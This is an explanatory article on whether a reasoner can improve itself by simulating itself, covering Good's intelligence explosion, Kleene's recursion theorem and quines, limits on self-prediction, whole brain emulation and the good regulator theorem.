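# Recursive self-improvement and whether a reasoner can improve its own reasoning by simulating itself

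## The argument that no reasoner can outthink itself by simulating itself

In recursive self-improvement, a system makes a more capable successor that is also better at making successors. The successor can be a changed version of the same system or a new one. Most discussion of the idea concerns artificial intelligence (AI), where it underlies the forecast that machines could one day improve themselves much faster than people can improve them.

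One objection to that forecast concerns self-simulation, in which a reasoner computes, step by step, what it would itself do or conclude. Such a reasoner seems able to reach only the conclusions it would have reached anyway, and more slowly. If designing a better mind requires self-simulation, then no mind can do it, and recursive self-improvement never starts.

Researchers still disagree about how much self-simulation matters. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on AI agents, describes recent work on whether a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can simulate itself. That work treats this ability as a threshold for recursive improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) connects such a threshold to the mathematician John von Neumann's work in the late 1940s on self-reproducing machines.

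### The intelligence explosion and the levels of self-improvement

The best-known argument for recursive self-improvement comes from the mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

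This reasoning applies however the machine goes about the design, whether it studies itself, studies other machines, or tries out designs and keeps the ones that work.

Many of Good's critics have attacked the word "unquestionably". A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considers the possibility that machine design has diminishing returns, as chess does. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it reaches about T log T after time T, which is barely faster than linear growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth can become infinite at a finite date, the most extreme scenario, only if the time needed for each pass through the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Both analyses concern how fast the loop runs once each generation can build a better one. The objection from self-simulation is more basic,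 since it would stop the loop in the first generation.

It also helps to know what counts as recursive. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguished three levels at which software can change itself:

- Self-modification changes the code without making it any better. Virus writers use it to hide their programs from detection software.
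- Self-improvement makes the software better within a fixed method. A genetic algorithm, for example, breeds better and better candidate solutions against a fixed measure of success, while the algorithm that does the breeding stays the same.
- Recursive self-improvement makes the improver better. Each version is better than the last at producing the next one, and may replace the original algorithm altogether.

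Yampolskiy illustrates how self-improvement can stall with the example of running a program that speeds up other programs on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. Buying more memory doesn't count as recursive self-improvement either, because the system gets no better at improving itself, though engineering a faster type of memory would count. When he wrote, Yampolskiy knew of no working software capable of recursive self-improvement.

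### The argument in premises

The objection runs as follows:

1. Simulating a reasoner step by step takes at least the time and memory that the reasoner itself takes.
2. A reasoner has only its own time and memory.
3. Therefore a reasoner that simulates itself can at best reproduce the conclusions it would have reached anyway, and no sooner.
4. A design for a better reasoner is a conclusion like any other. Therefore a reasoner cannot, by simulating itself, arrive at a better design than it would have reached without the simulation.

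A simulator's overhead is the number of real steps it spends on each simulated step. A reasoner with an overhead of 10 that simulates itself for 1,000 steps reaches step 100 of its own thinking. With an overhead of 1, the lowest the time premise allows, it reaches step 1,000, the same point it would have reached without simulating itself.

Some people extend the argument to conclude that AI cannot recursively improve itself at all. This requires the extra premise that finding a better design always involves self-simulation. The four steps above don't support that premise, and most of the dispute is about it.

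Yampolskiy states the central idea in a list of possible obstacles to recursive self-improvement: "An agent cannot predict what it will think without thinking it first." He also argues that a system needs all of its memory to model itself, which leaves no room to record the result. If it writes the result to external memory, that memory becomes part of the system, so the model must cover it too, and the problem repeats without end.

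This argument is persuasive for full self-simulation, which reproduces every step and every part of the reasoner's state, but much less so for anything short of that. Yampolskiy himself only suggested that a self-improving system might be "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to get its results is to run every step. Where shortcuts exist, a prediction can take less computation than the process it predicts. A reasoner also doesn't need infinite memory to hold a complete description of itself, as quines (programs that print their own source code) show.

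### Two forum exchanges

People have discussed the argument informally for years, and two threads on the web forum LessWrong show its strengths and weaknesses.

*Ask LW*, a thread about what its author called "ω-self-aware systems", recounts the author's conversation with a religious friend. The friend argued that even if materialism is true, people will never fully understand or replicate human intelligence, because a physical system would have to use its own resources to understand itself, and those resources would be part of what it had to understand.

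The author's answer was to add hardware. Suppose someone attaches to your brain a much larger "co-brain" that consciously perceives everything the original brain does. You now understand your original brain but not the combined system, so you add a co-co-brain that perceives the co-brain, and so on. The author called a system with n such layers n-self-aware, and one that can keep adding layers without limit ω-self-aware, after the mathematical symbol for the first infinite number. The author argued that denying that this is full self-understanding would be like denying that we understand the natural numbers because nobody has written them all down.

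This doesn't quite answer the friend, who claimed that no system understands the whole of itself. At every stage there is a top layer that nothing perceives, so the claim holds for every system in the series. The comparison with numbers is more helpful than the tower of brains. People understand the natural numbers because a short rule generates them, and someone who grasped a short rule for building each layer from the one below wouldn't need the layers, but their understanding would come from the rule rather than from simulation.

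The other commenters mostly challenged the friend's assumptions, but the friend remained unconvinced. One pointed out that nobody needs to understand Microsoft Windows in full to write an operating system, and that people rarely understand anything difficult with the brain alone, since they use pen and paper and work through the problem in pieces. Another observed that parents replicate human intelligence by having a child. A third granted that no physical system can simulate itself at full resolution, but added that we don't need to simulate every particle of a gas because we have gas laws. This commenter thought it was an open question whether the brain has similar laws.

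The other exchange took place in 2010 under "The Curve of Capability", a post by an AI researcher writing as rwallace, subtitled *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*. ("Foom" is forum slang for sudden runaway growth in capability.) In the post, rwallace argues that each doubling of resources tends to bring the same increase in capability. In computer chess, for example, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points. On this view, AI will improve steadily, without runaway growth.

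A commenter called XiXiDu suspected that the demands of self-knowledge might help explain this pattern, and asked whether an intelligence can simulate itself. Another commenter, Perplexed, answered yes, but only at reduced speed and perhaps with external memory. Perplexed then offered a "smarter answer", that of course it can, if it can pay for the computing resources.

XiXiDu's worry went further than the question. If an AI has to check each successor by extensive simulation, it must gather resources before it can improve, and so it cannot use the improvement to gather them. Perplexed replied by asking why the AI would have no access to outside resources, and why anyone should consider only a single AI when many might build the next generation together. (Perplexed also doubted that simulation was the right tool for the check, since nobody can run a program on every possible input, and preferred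 proof.)

Perplexed accepted that self-simulation is slow but rejected the premise that a reasoner has only its own resources. That seems right, because computers do acquire more hardware, but the extra hardware doesn't give self-simulation any advantage. If simulating itself slows a reasoner tenfold, it needs a machine ten times as fast just to keep up with its old self, and the same machine would let it do ten times as much thinking without the simulation.

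### Three meanings of "exceed"

Whether a reasoner can outthink itself depends a good deal on what "outthink" means. It could mean reaching the same conclusions sooner, better ones given more time, or ones the reasoner could never have reached.

The argument holds when the goal is to reach the same conclusions sooner. A full self-simulation passes through every step of the original, so it cannot finish first on the same hardware. Software does get faster, and Yampolskiy counts solving the same problems with less time or memory as a genuine kind of improvement. But a program gets faster when someone finds a shorter way to the answer, and a step-by-step simulation by definition repeats the original steps.

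A reasoner may still reach better conclusions if it has more time. Suppose it normally answers after 100 steps but has 1,000 available. It can use the other 900 to check its answer or try alternatives, and may well find a better one. The premises don't exclude this, because the phrase "the conclusions it would have reached anyway" doesn't specify a deadline. The improvement comes from the extra time, and simulation may add nothing to it. Still, if the reasoner stores what it worked out slowly, it can use those results immediately on the next problem and solve it faster.

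Outthinking itself could also mean that a reasoner reaches conclusions it could never otherwise have reached. Yampolskiy sketches an attempted impossibility proof that relies on this meaning. Suppose a program that cannot solve a certain problem rewrites its own code and then solves it. The program did the rewriting, so the rewriting counts as part of the solution. The program could therefore solve the problem all along, which contradicts the starting assumption.

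The proof is valid if "can solve" covers everything a program might do after any amount of self-modification. But it then doesn't rule out Good's intelligence explosion, which needs only machines that do in a day what would take people centuries. A general-purpose computer with unlimited time and memory can run any program that another computer can run, so by this standard no modern machine can solve more problems than a home computer from the 1980s.

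A program that receives nothing from outside gains almost no information, however often it rewrites itself. Yampolskiy reports a proof by Matt Mahoney about the algorithmic complexity of a self-improving program, which is the length of the shortest program that would produce it. By the nth version, this complexity has grown by no more than about the logarithm of n, because in a closed system the first version and the number n together determine the nth version, and writing down n takes about log n digits.

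A reasoner that simulates itself could still gain a great deal of skill. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine perfect play, yet no one can play perfectly, so a program can get better at chess without learning anything beyond the rules. Mahoney's result does mean that the reasoner must get any new facts about the world from outside itself.

### Simulating, understanding and improving

Versions of the argument also tend to shift between simulating a mind, understanding it and improving it. The friend in *Ask LW* went from claiming that people cannot fully understand intelligence to claiming that they cannot replicate it. Yampolskiy covers all three activities in one paragraph. He suggests that a system may be too complex to understand itself, as a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron in the tall tales who pulled himself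 out of a swamp. He then argues that a system cannot simulate itself, and compares a machine that produces more intelligence to a perpetual motion device.

These claims need separate support. A computer can simulate a gas particle by particle without anyone learning the gas laws, and a student who knows the laws can predict the pressure without a simulation. Parents produce new minds without simulating a mind or having a theory of one. Perpetual motion is impossible because energy is conserved, but nobody has shown that intelligence obeys a similar law. Von Neumann, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, held the opposite view, that machines above a critical size could build others more complex and capable than themselves.

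Improvement can even happen without self-knowledge. Yampolskiy describes a method that searches every possible program up to some length and selects one that it can prove is better. In theory this finds an improvement if one exists, but the search takes far too long to be practical. The method still needs a way to recognise a better program, which is also hard. A change that helps with chess may hurt at poker, and Yampolskiy notes that testing for intelligence above the tester's own level remains unsolved. Any system that tries to improve itself faces this difficulty, whether or not it simulates itself.

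Those who think self-simulation can help usually reply that a machine need only simulate the critical aspects of its reasoning, not its whole mind, much as the gas laws relate pressure and temperature without tracking each particle. If such aspects exist and take little enough computation to simulate, the premise that a simulation requires at least as much computation as the original no longer applies.

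None of this can be settled for reasoners in general, because so much depends on how a particular system works. For any system that appears to improve itself, it is worth asking:

- What does it simulate? It may be the whole system, a part of it, a cheaper stand-in, or something else entirely, such as a game.
- What does the simulation cost, in overhead and in outside resources?
- What judges the result? The judge, or verifier, might be a test suite, a proof checker, the rules of a game or another model.
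- Where does any gain come from? Candidates include extra time, information from outside, a better method, and the self-simulation itself.

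## A program that runs its own source code

The simplest reasoner that can simulate itself is a computer program with access to its own source code. Programmers have known for decades how to write one. Because programs are mathematical objects, mathematicians can prove what such a program can and cannot compute about itself.

### How a program can contain its own text

It isn't obvious that a program can contain its own text. Suppose a program prints a message that is supposed to be the whole program. The program must include both the message and the command that prints it, so it is longer than the message. Lengthening the message also lengthens the program, so the message can never be the whole program.

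A quine avoids this problem by using one piece of text twice. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give a one-line example in the programming language Python. Without an optional label, it reads:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The first half stores a template under the name c. The template is the program's text with a gap marked by %r. (Python writes an ordinary percent sign inside a template as %%.) The second half fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which matches the line above character for character.

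Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine works the same way. It has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates a blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller that operates the other two. The blueprint describes all three parts. The copier duplicates the blueprint, then the constructor builds a new machine from one copy, and the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine. The blueprint doesn't need to describe itself, because the copier makes the new machine's blueprint.

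### Kleene's second recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene published the general result behind both constructions in 1938. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) points out that his proof in essence constructs a self-reproducing program, although nobody then had a computer that could run it.

To state the theorem, give every possible program a number that encodes its text, and write φ(e, y) for the output of program e on input y. Let f be any total computable function from programs to programs, which means a mechanical procedure that turns each program into some program and always finishes. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that there is a program e such that, for every input y,

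φ(e, y) = φ(f(e), y)

For any mechanical way of altering programs, at least one program behaves exactly like its altered version. For example, suppose f turns each program x into a program that prints x. By the theorem, some program e behaves like f(e), so e prints its own source code. Such a program is called a quine.

*A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* outlines a proof that takes only a few lines:

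1. For each program m, let s(m) be the program that runs m on its own number, applies f to the result, and then runs the program that comes out.
2. Writing s(m) down doesn't require running it, so s is itself a mechanical procedure that always finishes. Some program t therefore computes s.
3. Let e be s(t). When e runs, it first runs t on t, which gives s(t), or in other words e. It then applies f, which gives f(e), and runs that.

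So e behaves like f(e), as the theorem requires.

*Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) explains that the theorem allows programmers to write a program as if its full text were already available to it. Many programming languages have a command that executes any text as a program. In such a language, a program can run itself by passing its own text to that command.

### Simulating itself for T steps

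For a fixed number T, let f turn each program x into a program that simulates the first T steps of x and outputs the result. By Kleene's theorem, some program e behaves like f(e), so running e amounts to simulating e for T steps. The mathematician Nigel Cutland called this program "introspection", and Zhang and colleagues argue that sustained self-improvement requires something like it.

Without the limit T, the program would never produce an answer, because it would simulate itself simulating itself, and so on, with no level ever finishing. Zhang and colleagues instead say that f would not be total without the limit, so Kleene's theorem wouldn't apply. That is correct if f runs the simulation. If f only writes the simulating program, as it does here, the theorem still applies without the limit. But it doesn't help, because the equation then reduces to the fact that e behaves like e, which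 is true of every program, and the program that the proof constructs runs forever.

With the limit in place, the program finishes. If the overhead is 10 and T is 1,000, it takes about 10,000 steps and then outputs the state it was in at step 1,000.

Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, applies the same idea to a whole universe. He proves that, under two assumptions, a universe could contain a computer that simulates all of it, including the computer. The first is that a computer can calculate how the universe evolves, and the second is that the universe can contain a general-purpose computer whose memory can keep growing. For any future moment, this computer could then start with a program that is certain to finish and output the state of everything at that moment, including the computer itself.

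However, the computer always finishes after the moment it simulates. If its output were ready by that moment, its memory would hold a description of both itself and the rest of the universe. The memory would then have to be longer than itself, which is impossible.

Wolpert also describes a computer that produces one such report after another. It completes its report on each moment at the next one, so its latest report always describes an earlier moment.

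Another of Wolpert's examples shows how little work the "self" part of self-simulation can involve. The computer counts until the target time arrives, records what is in its own memory, and then calculates the state of everything else. He regards this as a mild form of cheating, but it meets his definition of self-simulation because a computer that finishes after the target time can look up its own past state instead of calculating it.

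### A million steps, or an hour of thought

Suppose a self-simulating program with an overhead of 10 runs for a million steps. The copy it simulates gets through 100,000 steps, the copy inside that one gets through 10,000, and the next ones get through 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. At most about six nested levels fit. In practice there would be fewer, because each level needs some steps to get started.

A person with the same overhead would need ten hours to simulate one hour of their own thought. If they began at noon, they would finish simulating the hour from noon to one at ten in the evening, nine hours after it ended. They would also find nothing interesting in it, because they had spent that hour simulating its first six minutes, and those six minutes simulating the first 36 seconds.

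A reasoner that simulates itself presumably wants to know what it would have thought about a problem if it had spent an hour on it. Wolpert draws a similar distinction for computers. A universal machine, which can run any program, can receive its own code together with a problem. It then works out what it would do if given only the problem, which differs from what it is actually doing. This is a good simulation of a copy of itself in a different situation, but it takes ten hours to find out what one hour of ordinary thinking would have shown.

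### Memory

A quine contains its own text, but that text is only the program's starting point. A running program also has a current state, which is everything in its memory at that moment, including partial results. Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008) observe in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* that no finite system can contain itself as a proper part. Yampolskiy's point about memory applies here, because a literal copy of the current state would leave no room for a simulator.

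Compression can shorten some memory states but not all. A memory full of zeros has a very short description. But a memory of n bits has 2^n possible states, and only 2^n − 1 strings are shorter than n bits, so under any method of compression at least one state has no shorter description. A machine with fixed memory therefore cannot run a program that must always be able to hold its complete current state plus a working simulator.

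*Diagonalizing Through the $\omega$-Chain* (2026) finds the same kind of limit for time. A machine with a fixed time limit cannot simulate itself within that limit, and the paper extends this to any device with finite resources and a positive overhead, such as a circuit of fixed depth. It traces the obstacle to a theorem by William Lawvere, which implies that a machine has too few states to represent every function of those states. For example, a machine with three states has eight possible yes-or-no properties, since each property may hold or fail in each state, so it cannot represent each property with a different state.

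Extra memory removes part of the difficulty. Yampolskiy objects that the model must then cover the extra memory too, which is true of a model of the system's current state. But a program can save a snapshot of an earlier state and simulate forward from there, and the snapshot doesn't have to include memory the program acquired later. The drawback is that the simulation starts in the past, as Wolpert's does.

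### Programs that do the opposite

No predictor can correctly predict the output of every program, however much time and memory it has. Suppose a predictor P takes the text of any program and predicts whether that program will output yes or no. Kleene's theorem lets us write a program D that obtains its own text, runs P on it, and outputs the opposite of P's prediction, so any prediction P makes about D is wrong. If P runs forever on D's text, D also runs forever, but then P has made no prediction.

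The mathematician Alan Turing used this kind of argument, called diagonalisation, to prove that no program can tell in general whether other programs will ever stop. Zhang and colleagues show that it is also impossible to decide in general whether a change to a program is an improvement.

According to notes that Calude and colleagues quote, the logician Kurt Gödel thought that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that a "mischievous person" who learned it could act so as to prove it wrong. He concluded that such a theory exists and that no mischievous person will ever learn it. He saw no conflict between free will and knowing exactly what one will do, because people don't deliberately do the opposite of what they want.

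Gödel's remark shows that the limit is narrow. P fails to predict D because D has access to P and outputs the opposite of what P predicts. A program that always outputs yes is easy to predict, even if it also has access to P.

Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) proves a version that doesn't mention programs. It defines an "inference device" as anything with an adjustable setting and a yes-or-no output, which covers instruments that observe, computers that predict and systems that remember. A device can infer a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question about the quantity, some setting guarantees that the output is the right answer. Suppose the quantity is the device's own output and the question is "Is your output no?" If the device outputs yes, the right answer is no, and if it outputs no, the right answer is yes. No setting works, so no device can infer its own output in this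 sense.

The proof depends only on the device being part of the world that it makes inferences about, not on chaos, quantum mechanics or any other feature of physics. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) notes that a second device may be able to infer what the first cannot. But if two devices are fully separate, at least one of them cannot fully predict the other's output.

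### Time

P and D had no time limit. A reasoner trying to outthink itself needs a prediction early enough to use, which is possible only if something can predict programs faster than they run.

Calude and colleagues give a short proof that no universal machine can reproduce the output of every program in less time than the program takes on that machine. Suppose one could, and consider the fastest program that produces a given output. The machine would have to produce that output even faster, which contradicts the assumption that this program was the fastest.

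The physicist Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, reaches a similar conclusion about decisions. He considers "deciders", which answer yes or no to a problem within a time limit T that depends on the length of the input. Silence counts as no. (In his example, a dog that hasn't decided to flee by a certain point must fight.) His argument goes as follows:

1. Draw up a table with a row for each decider and a column for each problem, and number both. Each cell holds one decider's answer to one problem.
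2. Suppose that some method can work out any cell within the time limit.
3. Build a decider that, given problem k, uses the method to find decider k's answer to problem k, and then gives the opposite answer.
4. This new decider also keeps to the time limit, so it has a row in the table. In the column with its own number, its answer must be the opposite of its answer.

This is a contradiction, so no method can work out every cell within the limit. The argument is a version of the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. According to the theorem, computers with enough extra time can solve strictly more problems. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that about T² time is enough for the contrary decider.

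Lloyd then applies the same argument to deciders that answer questions about their own decisions, and shows that they cannot always answer within the limit. He concludes that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself."

Lloyd's proof shows that any general method for predicting decisions must take longer than the decider does for some decisions. The proof does not cover averages, so it does not support his statement that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must on average put in at least as much computation as we do. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) describes the general method Lloyd considers as one that must predict the answers of all deciders for all inputs. Few predictors in real life need to do that.

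Lloyd is a good example. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time and then order a half plate of chile rellenos. He felt until the last moment that he might choose anything, but his wife always knew what he would order. Her method would presumably fail for most other customers, but it was much faster than his deliberation and always right about him.

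The theorem is about the number of steps, not the time they take. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates your brain faster than the brain works and shows you your decision before you have made it. The proof allows this, because the computer could carry out more steps than the brain and still finish first.

### Where the self-description comes from

Kleene's theorem shows that a program can have a complete description of itself, but not that the program could have discovered that description. In *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, Svozil (2016) proves that any deterministic system capable of general computation can represent a complete theory of itself, but adds that how the system could obtain the theory is a separate question.

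Calude, Svozil and their colleagues trace the distinction between "passive" and "active" self-descriptions to von Neumann. A passive self-description comes from outside, as if from a god who knows how the system works. A finite system can contain such a description and use it to simulate itself. An active self-description is one the system obtains by inspecting itself, and in general it cannot obtain a complete one this way.

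One reason for this is that no general procedure can work out a system's rules from its behaviour, even when the system is oneself. The other is that inspecting a system can change it. For example, a program that takes notes on the contents of its memory changes that memory if it stores the notes there. Svozil allows that in classical physics the disturbance can be as small as one likes, as when a very light pendulum is used to measure a very heavy one. In quantum physics, an interaction involves at least one indivisible quantum, so the disturbance has a minimum size.

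Most of these difficulties don't apply to ordinary software. A program's source code is stored in a file, and the operating system can supply an exact copy without disturbing the running program. The copy is a description from outside, but obtaining it takes almost no computation. People have no such file and must infer how they think from how they behave and what they notice. Even having a complete file would not mean understanding it, since a program can print its own source code without analysing any of it.

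### What remains possible

These theorems differ in how much they rule out. Wolpert's result about delay applies to every computer that outputs its own complete state along with the state of its surroundings. The proofs by Lloyd and by Calude and colleagues rule out only a general method that is always faster than the program it predicts. The diagonal arguments rule out a predictor that is right about every program, including programs that use the predictor to contradict it. So a reasoner cannot have a method of self-prediction that is complete, works in every case and finishes before the behavior it predicts.

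Weaker kinds of prediction are still possible:

- Bounded and slower prediction works, as Cutland's program shows. It can be useful when something has gone wrong. A program that saved its state before an error can replay the steps that led to it, and it doesn't matter that the replay is slow.
- Approximate prediction can be quite accurate. Lloyd notes that any method for predicting decisions must fail some of the time, but that better methods can bring the failure rate lower and lower.
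- Special cases can have shortcuts. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time needs about a million steps. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives its output, 500,000,500,000, in three operations.

A reasoner can also predict a changed copy of itself. Kleene's theorem covers this case too, because f can alter a program before simulating it. Suppose a program takes 1,000 steps to solve each problem of a certain kind. It changes one setting in a copy of its text and simulates the copy on ten test problems. The copy takes only 900 steps for each. With an overhead of 10, the test takes 90,000 steps. If the program adopts the change, it saves 100 steps on every later problem and makes up for the test after 900 of them.

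Here the program learns something from the simulation that it would not have learned by carrying on as before. If it can run the copy directly, the test takes fewer steps than simulation does. It needs only 9,000, and the change saves that many after 90 problems. Either way, ten problems may be too few to show that the change is a good one, and the program can't use Kleene's theorem to choose which setting to change.

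## An emulated human mind, and how much of a mind must be copied

A program can obtain an exact copy of its own source code, but people have no file that describes how they think. Whole brain emulation would give them one by scanning a particular brain in great detail and using the scan to build software that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody can yet do this for a human being.

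An emulated person would have complete access to their own code and could copy, run and alter it, but they would understand it no better than you understand your own neurons. Their ordinary thinking wouldn't count as self-simulation, any more than yours does. If they used their own share of the computer to run a second emulation of themselves, they would face the same delays as a program that simulates itself.

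### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, define an emulation as a copy with all the relevant properties of the original, and a simulation as a copy with only some of them. Which properties are relevant is the hard question. Their roadmap lists eleven levels of detail at which software could represent a brain:

| Level | What the software represents |
|---|---|
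| 1 | Information and how the mind processes it, without any neurons |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Populations of neurons and their average activity |
| 4 | The firing of neurons and the changing state of their connections (synapses) |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in the cell membranes |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
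| 7–9 | Proteins, the activity of genes, and the layout of protein complexes in the cell |
| 10 | The positions of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts thought an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9.

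Emulating a brain would require a database of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes, but little understanding of the brain as a whole. If the database and rules are right, the behaviour of the whole brain should follow, whether or not anyone can explain it.

This works only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that large-scale events don't depend on the details of much smaller ones. A computer has it, because software can reproduce the machine's logic without tracking the electric currents. Lasers have it too, but turbulent fluids don't, so predicting their large swirls requires simulating the small ones. If the brain resembled a turbulent fluid at every level, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

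Existing simulations are far from a human brain. *The first AI probably won't be very smart*, a forum thread from 2014, mentions a supercomputer that needed 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in a network with about 2% as many neurons as a human brain, 2,400 times slower than real time. In November 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle and its Japanese partners presented a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. It had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and took about 32 seconds to simulate one second. It left out the rest of the brain and the changes in synapses that allow an animal to learn. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 9,000 times as many.

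### Speed, copies and trial edits

If emulation works, an emulated person running at 1,000 times human speed would get through a year of thought in under nine hours, but no single thought would be any better than before. For this reason, Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, doesn't count greater speed as greater intelligence. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, does, because human-level thinking achieves more when it happens a thousand times faster. They disagree mainly about the word "intelligence", since extra thinking time can improve an answer either way.

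Loosemore imagines a scientist at this speed going from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. That is a little optimistic, since Einstein published special relativity nine years after he left school, which would come to just over three days. A more serious limit is that the outside world doesn't speed up. A week spent waiting for a silicon crystal to grow would feel like 19 years to the scientist. Loosemore accepts that some experiments may be slow by nature, but suggests that a clever enough experimenter might find quicker ones.

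Speed alone could even be recursive. Chalmers quotes a scenario from 1996 by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computers double in speed after every two years of work, as the designers experience it. If the designers run on the computers they design, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

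after which the speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. Physics doesn't, but the early steps break no physical law. An emulated engineer in this scenario works on chips and needs to know nothing about their own mind. Each generation still makes the next one faster at designing its successor, so the process is recursive without any self-simulation. It does depend on every doubling taking the same amount of thought, and on factories keeping up.

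Emulated people could also make copies of themselves. Once one emulated physicist exists, running a hundred more requires only more hardware. A hundred copies can work on a hundred problems at once, but they can't finish a single long chain of reasoning any sooner than one could.

The ability to make trial edits may matter more. *The first AI probably won't be very smart* argued that reading your own source code isn't enough for self-improvement, since people can already read their own DNA and this hasn't led to an intelligence explosion. Commenters replied that self-improvement depends on being able to change the code and on how long it takes to find out whether a change works. Testing a change to DNA takes years because a child has to grow up first, while software can often be tested within minutes.

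An emulated person could save a backup, change something in a copy, and set the copy a range of problems. They could then adopt the change if the copy did better, or restore the backup if it did worse. Even a change whose effects appeared only after a year of thinking would take less than nine hours to test at 1,000 times human speed. Whether it would be acceptable to discard a copy that may be conscious is a serious question.

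The copy just runs, and the test problems act as the verifier. Nothing in this procedure simulates itself or needs to know why a change works. But a brain has trillions of connections, and most blind changes to them would presumably do harm or have no effect. Someone who knew what the connections were for could search much more efficiently.

### Methods that can be extended

Chalmers calls a method of making minds extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level minds, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make them more intelligent. Whole brain emulation has the same limitation. Greater accuracy makes an emulation more capable up to a point. Beyond that, it only makes the emulation a more faithful copy of the same person, so a perfect emulation of an average mathematician would still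 be an average mathematician.

He expects other methods to be extendible. Programmers can nearly always improve a program. If machine learning produced a human-level system, researchers could probably improve the learning algorithm or train the system longer, and artificial evolution could likewise continue.

Emulation might still lead to greater intelligence indirectly. Chalmers suggests that emulated researchers, running fast or in large clusters, might discover an extendible method sooner than we would. People might also learn enough from emulations to modify them in useful ways. The gain in intelligence would then come from the new method or the modifications rather than from the copying.

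An extendible method can also stall. Chalmers considers a case where a 10% gain in intelligence leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence could then keep increasing forever without rising more than about 21% above its starting point.

### Copying only the parts that matter

A full copy is therefore slow to simulate and hard to improve. The reply that only the critical aspects of reasoning need copying goes as follows:

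1. What makes a reasoner useful is how its conclusions depend on the information it receives.
2. Most of the physical detail inside the reasoner makes no difference to this.
3. A model that leaves out such detail can take much less computation than the reasoner itself.
4. A reasoner can therefore run a model of the critical aspects of its own thinking faster than it thinks, and use the model to try out changes.

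The gas laws are the standard example. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, yet you can work out in your head that halving its volume at a constant temperature roughly doubles its pressure. The commenter who raised the gas laws in *Ask LW* argued that understanding something usually means finding out which of its parts matter for the function you care about. On this view, someone who knows the gas laws understands a gas better than someone who only has a complete simulation of it.

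The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is a similar example for a process of reasoning. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A child can learn the rule that solves it, but with 64 discs the solution takes 2^64 − 1 moves, or about 585 billion years at one move per second. A commenter in *The first AI probably won't be very smart* used the puzzle to show that someone can fully understand a method they could never carry out.

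Artificial ears are a closer analogy to the brain. A cochlear implant picks up sound with a microphone, splits it into frequency bands, and stimulates the auditory nerve through about twenty electrodes. These replace thousands of sensory cells while reproducing almost none of their biology. Hundreds of thousands of people use an implant, and many can follow a conversation. Brains also seem to tolerate changes in much of their physical detail, since people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug.

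However, an ear's function is fairly simple, and engineers knew what it was. Nobody knows how many features of a brain its reasoning depends on. Implant users can also tell the difference from natural hearing, and music often sounds poor to them, so which features are critical depends on what the copy is for.

### The good regulator theorem

A theorem from 1970 seems to put the reply on firmer ground. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator, which is anything that acts on a system to control what happens. The system is in some state s, the regulator takes some action r, and together these determine an outcome z. A regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. In mathematical terms, it minimises the entropy

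H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

The proof is short:

1. Suppose that, in the same state, the best possible regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another.
2. If the two actions led to different outcomes, the regulator could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall. It would then not have been the best possible.
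3. So the two actions must lead to the same outcome, and switching between them serves no purpose.
4. The simplest of the best regulators therefore takes exactly one action in each state, which means that its action is a function of the state.

An automatic railway signal should be green if the track ahead is clear and red if there is a train, a cow or a fallen tree on it. The simplest good controller treats all three obstacles alike, because the differences between them don't affect what it should do. Mathematicians call such a simplified copy a homomorphic image, and *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem in these terms. The abstract of the original paper uses the stricter word "isomorphic", which would normally imply a one-to-one match between the states of the two systems.

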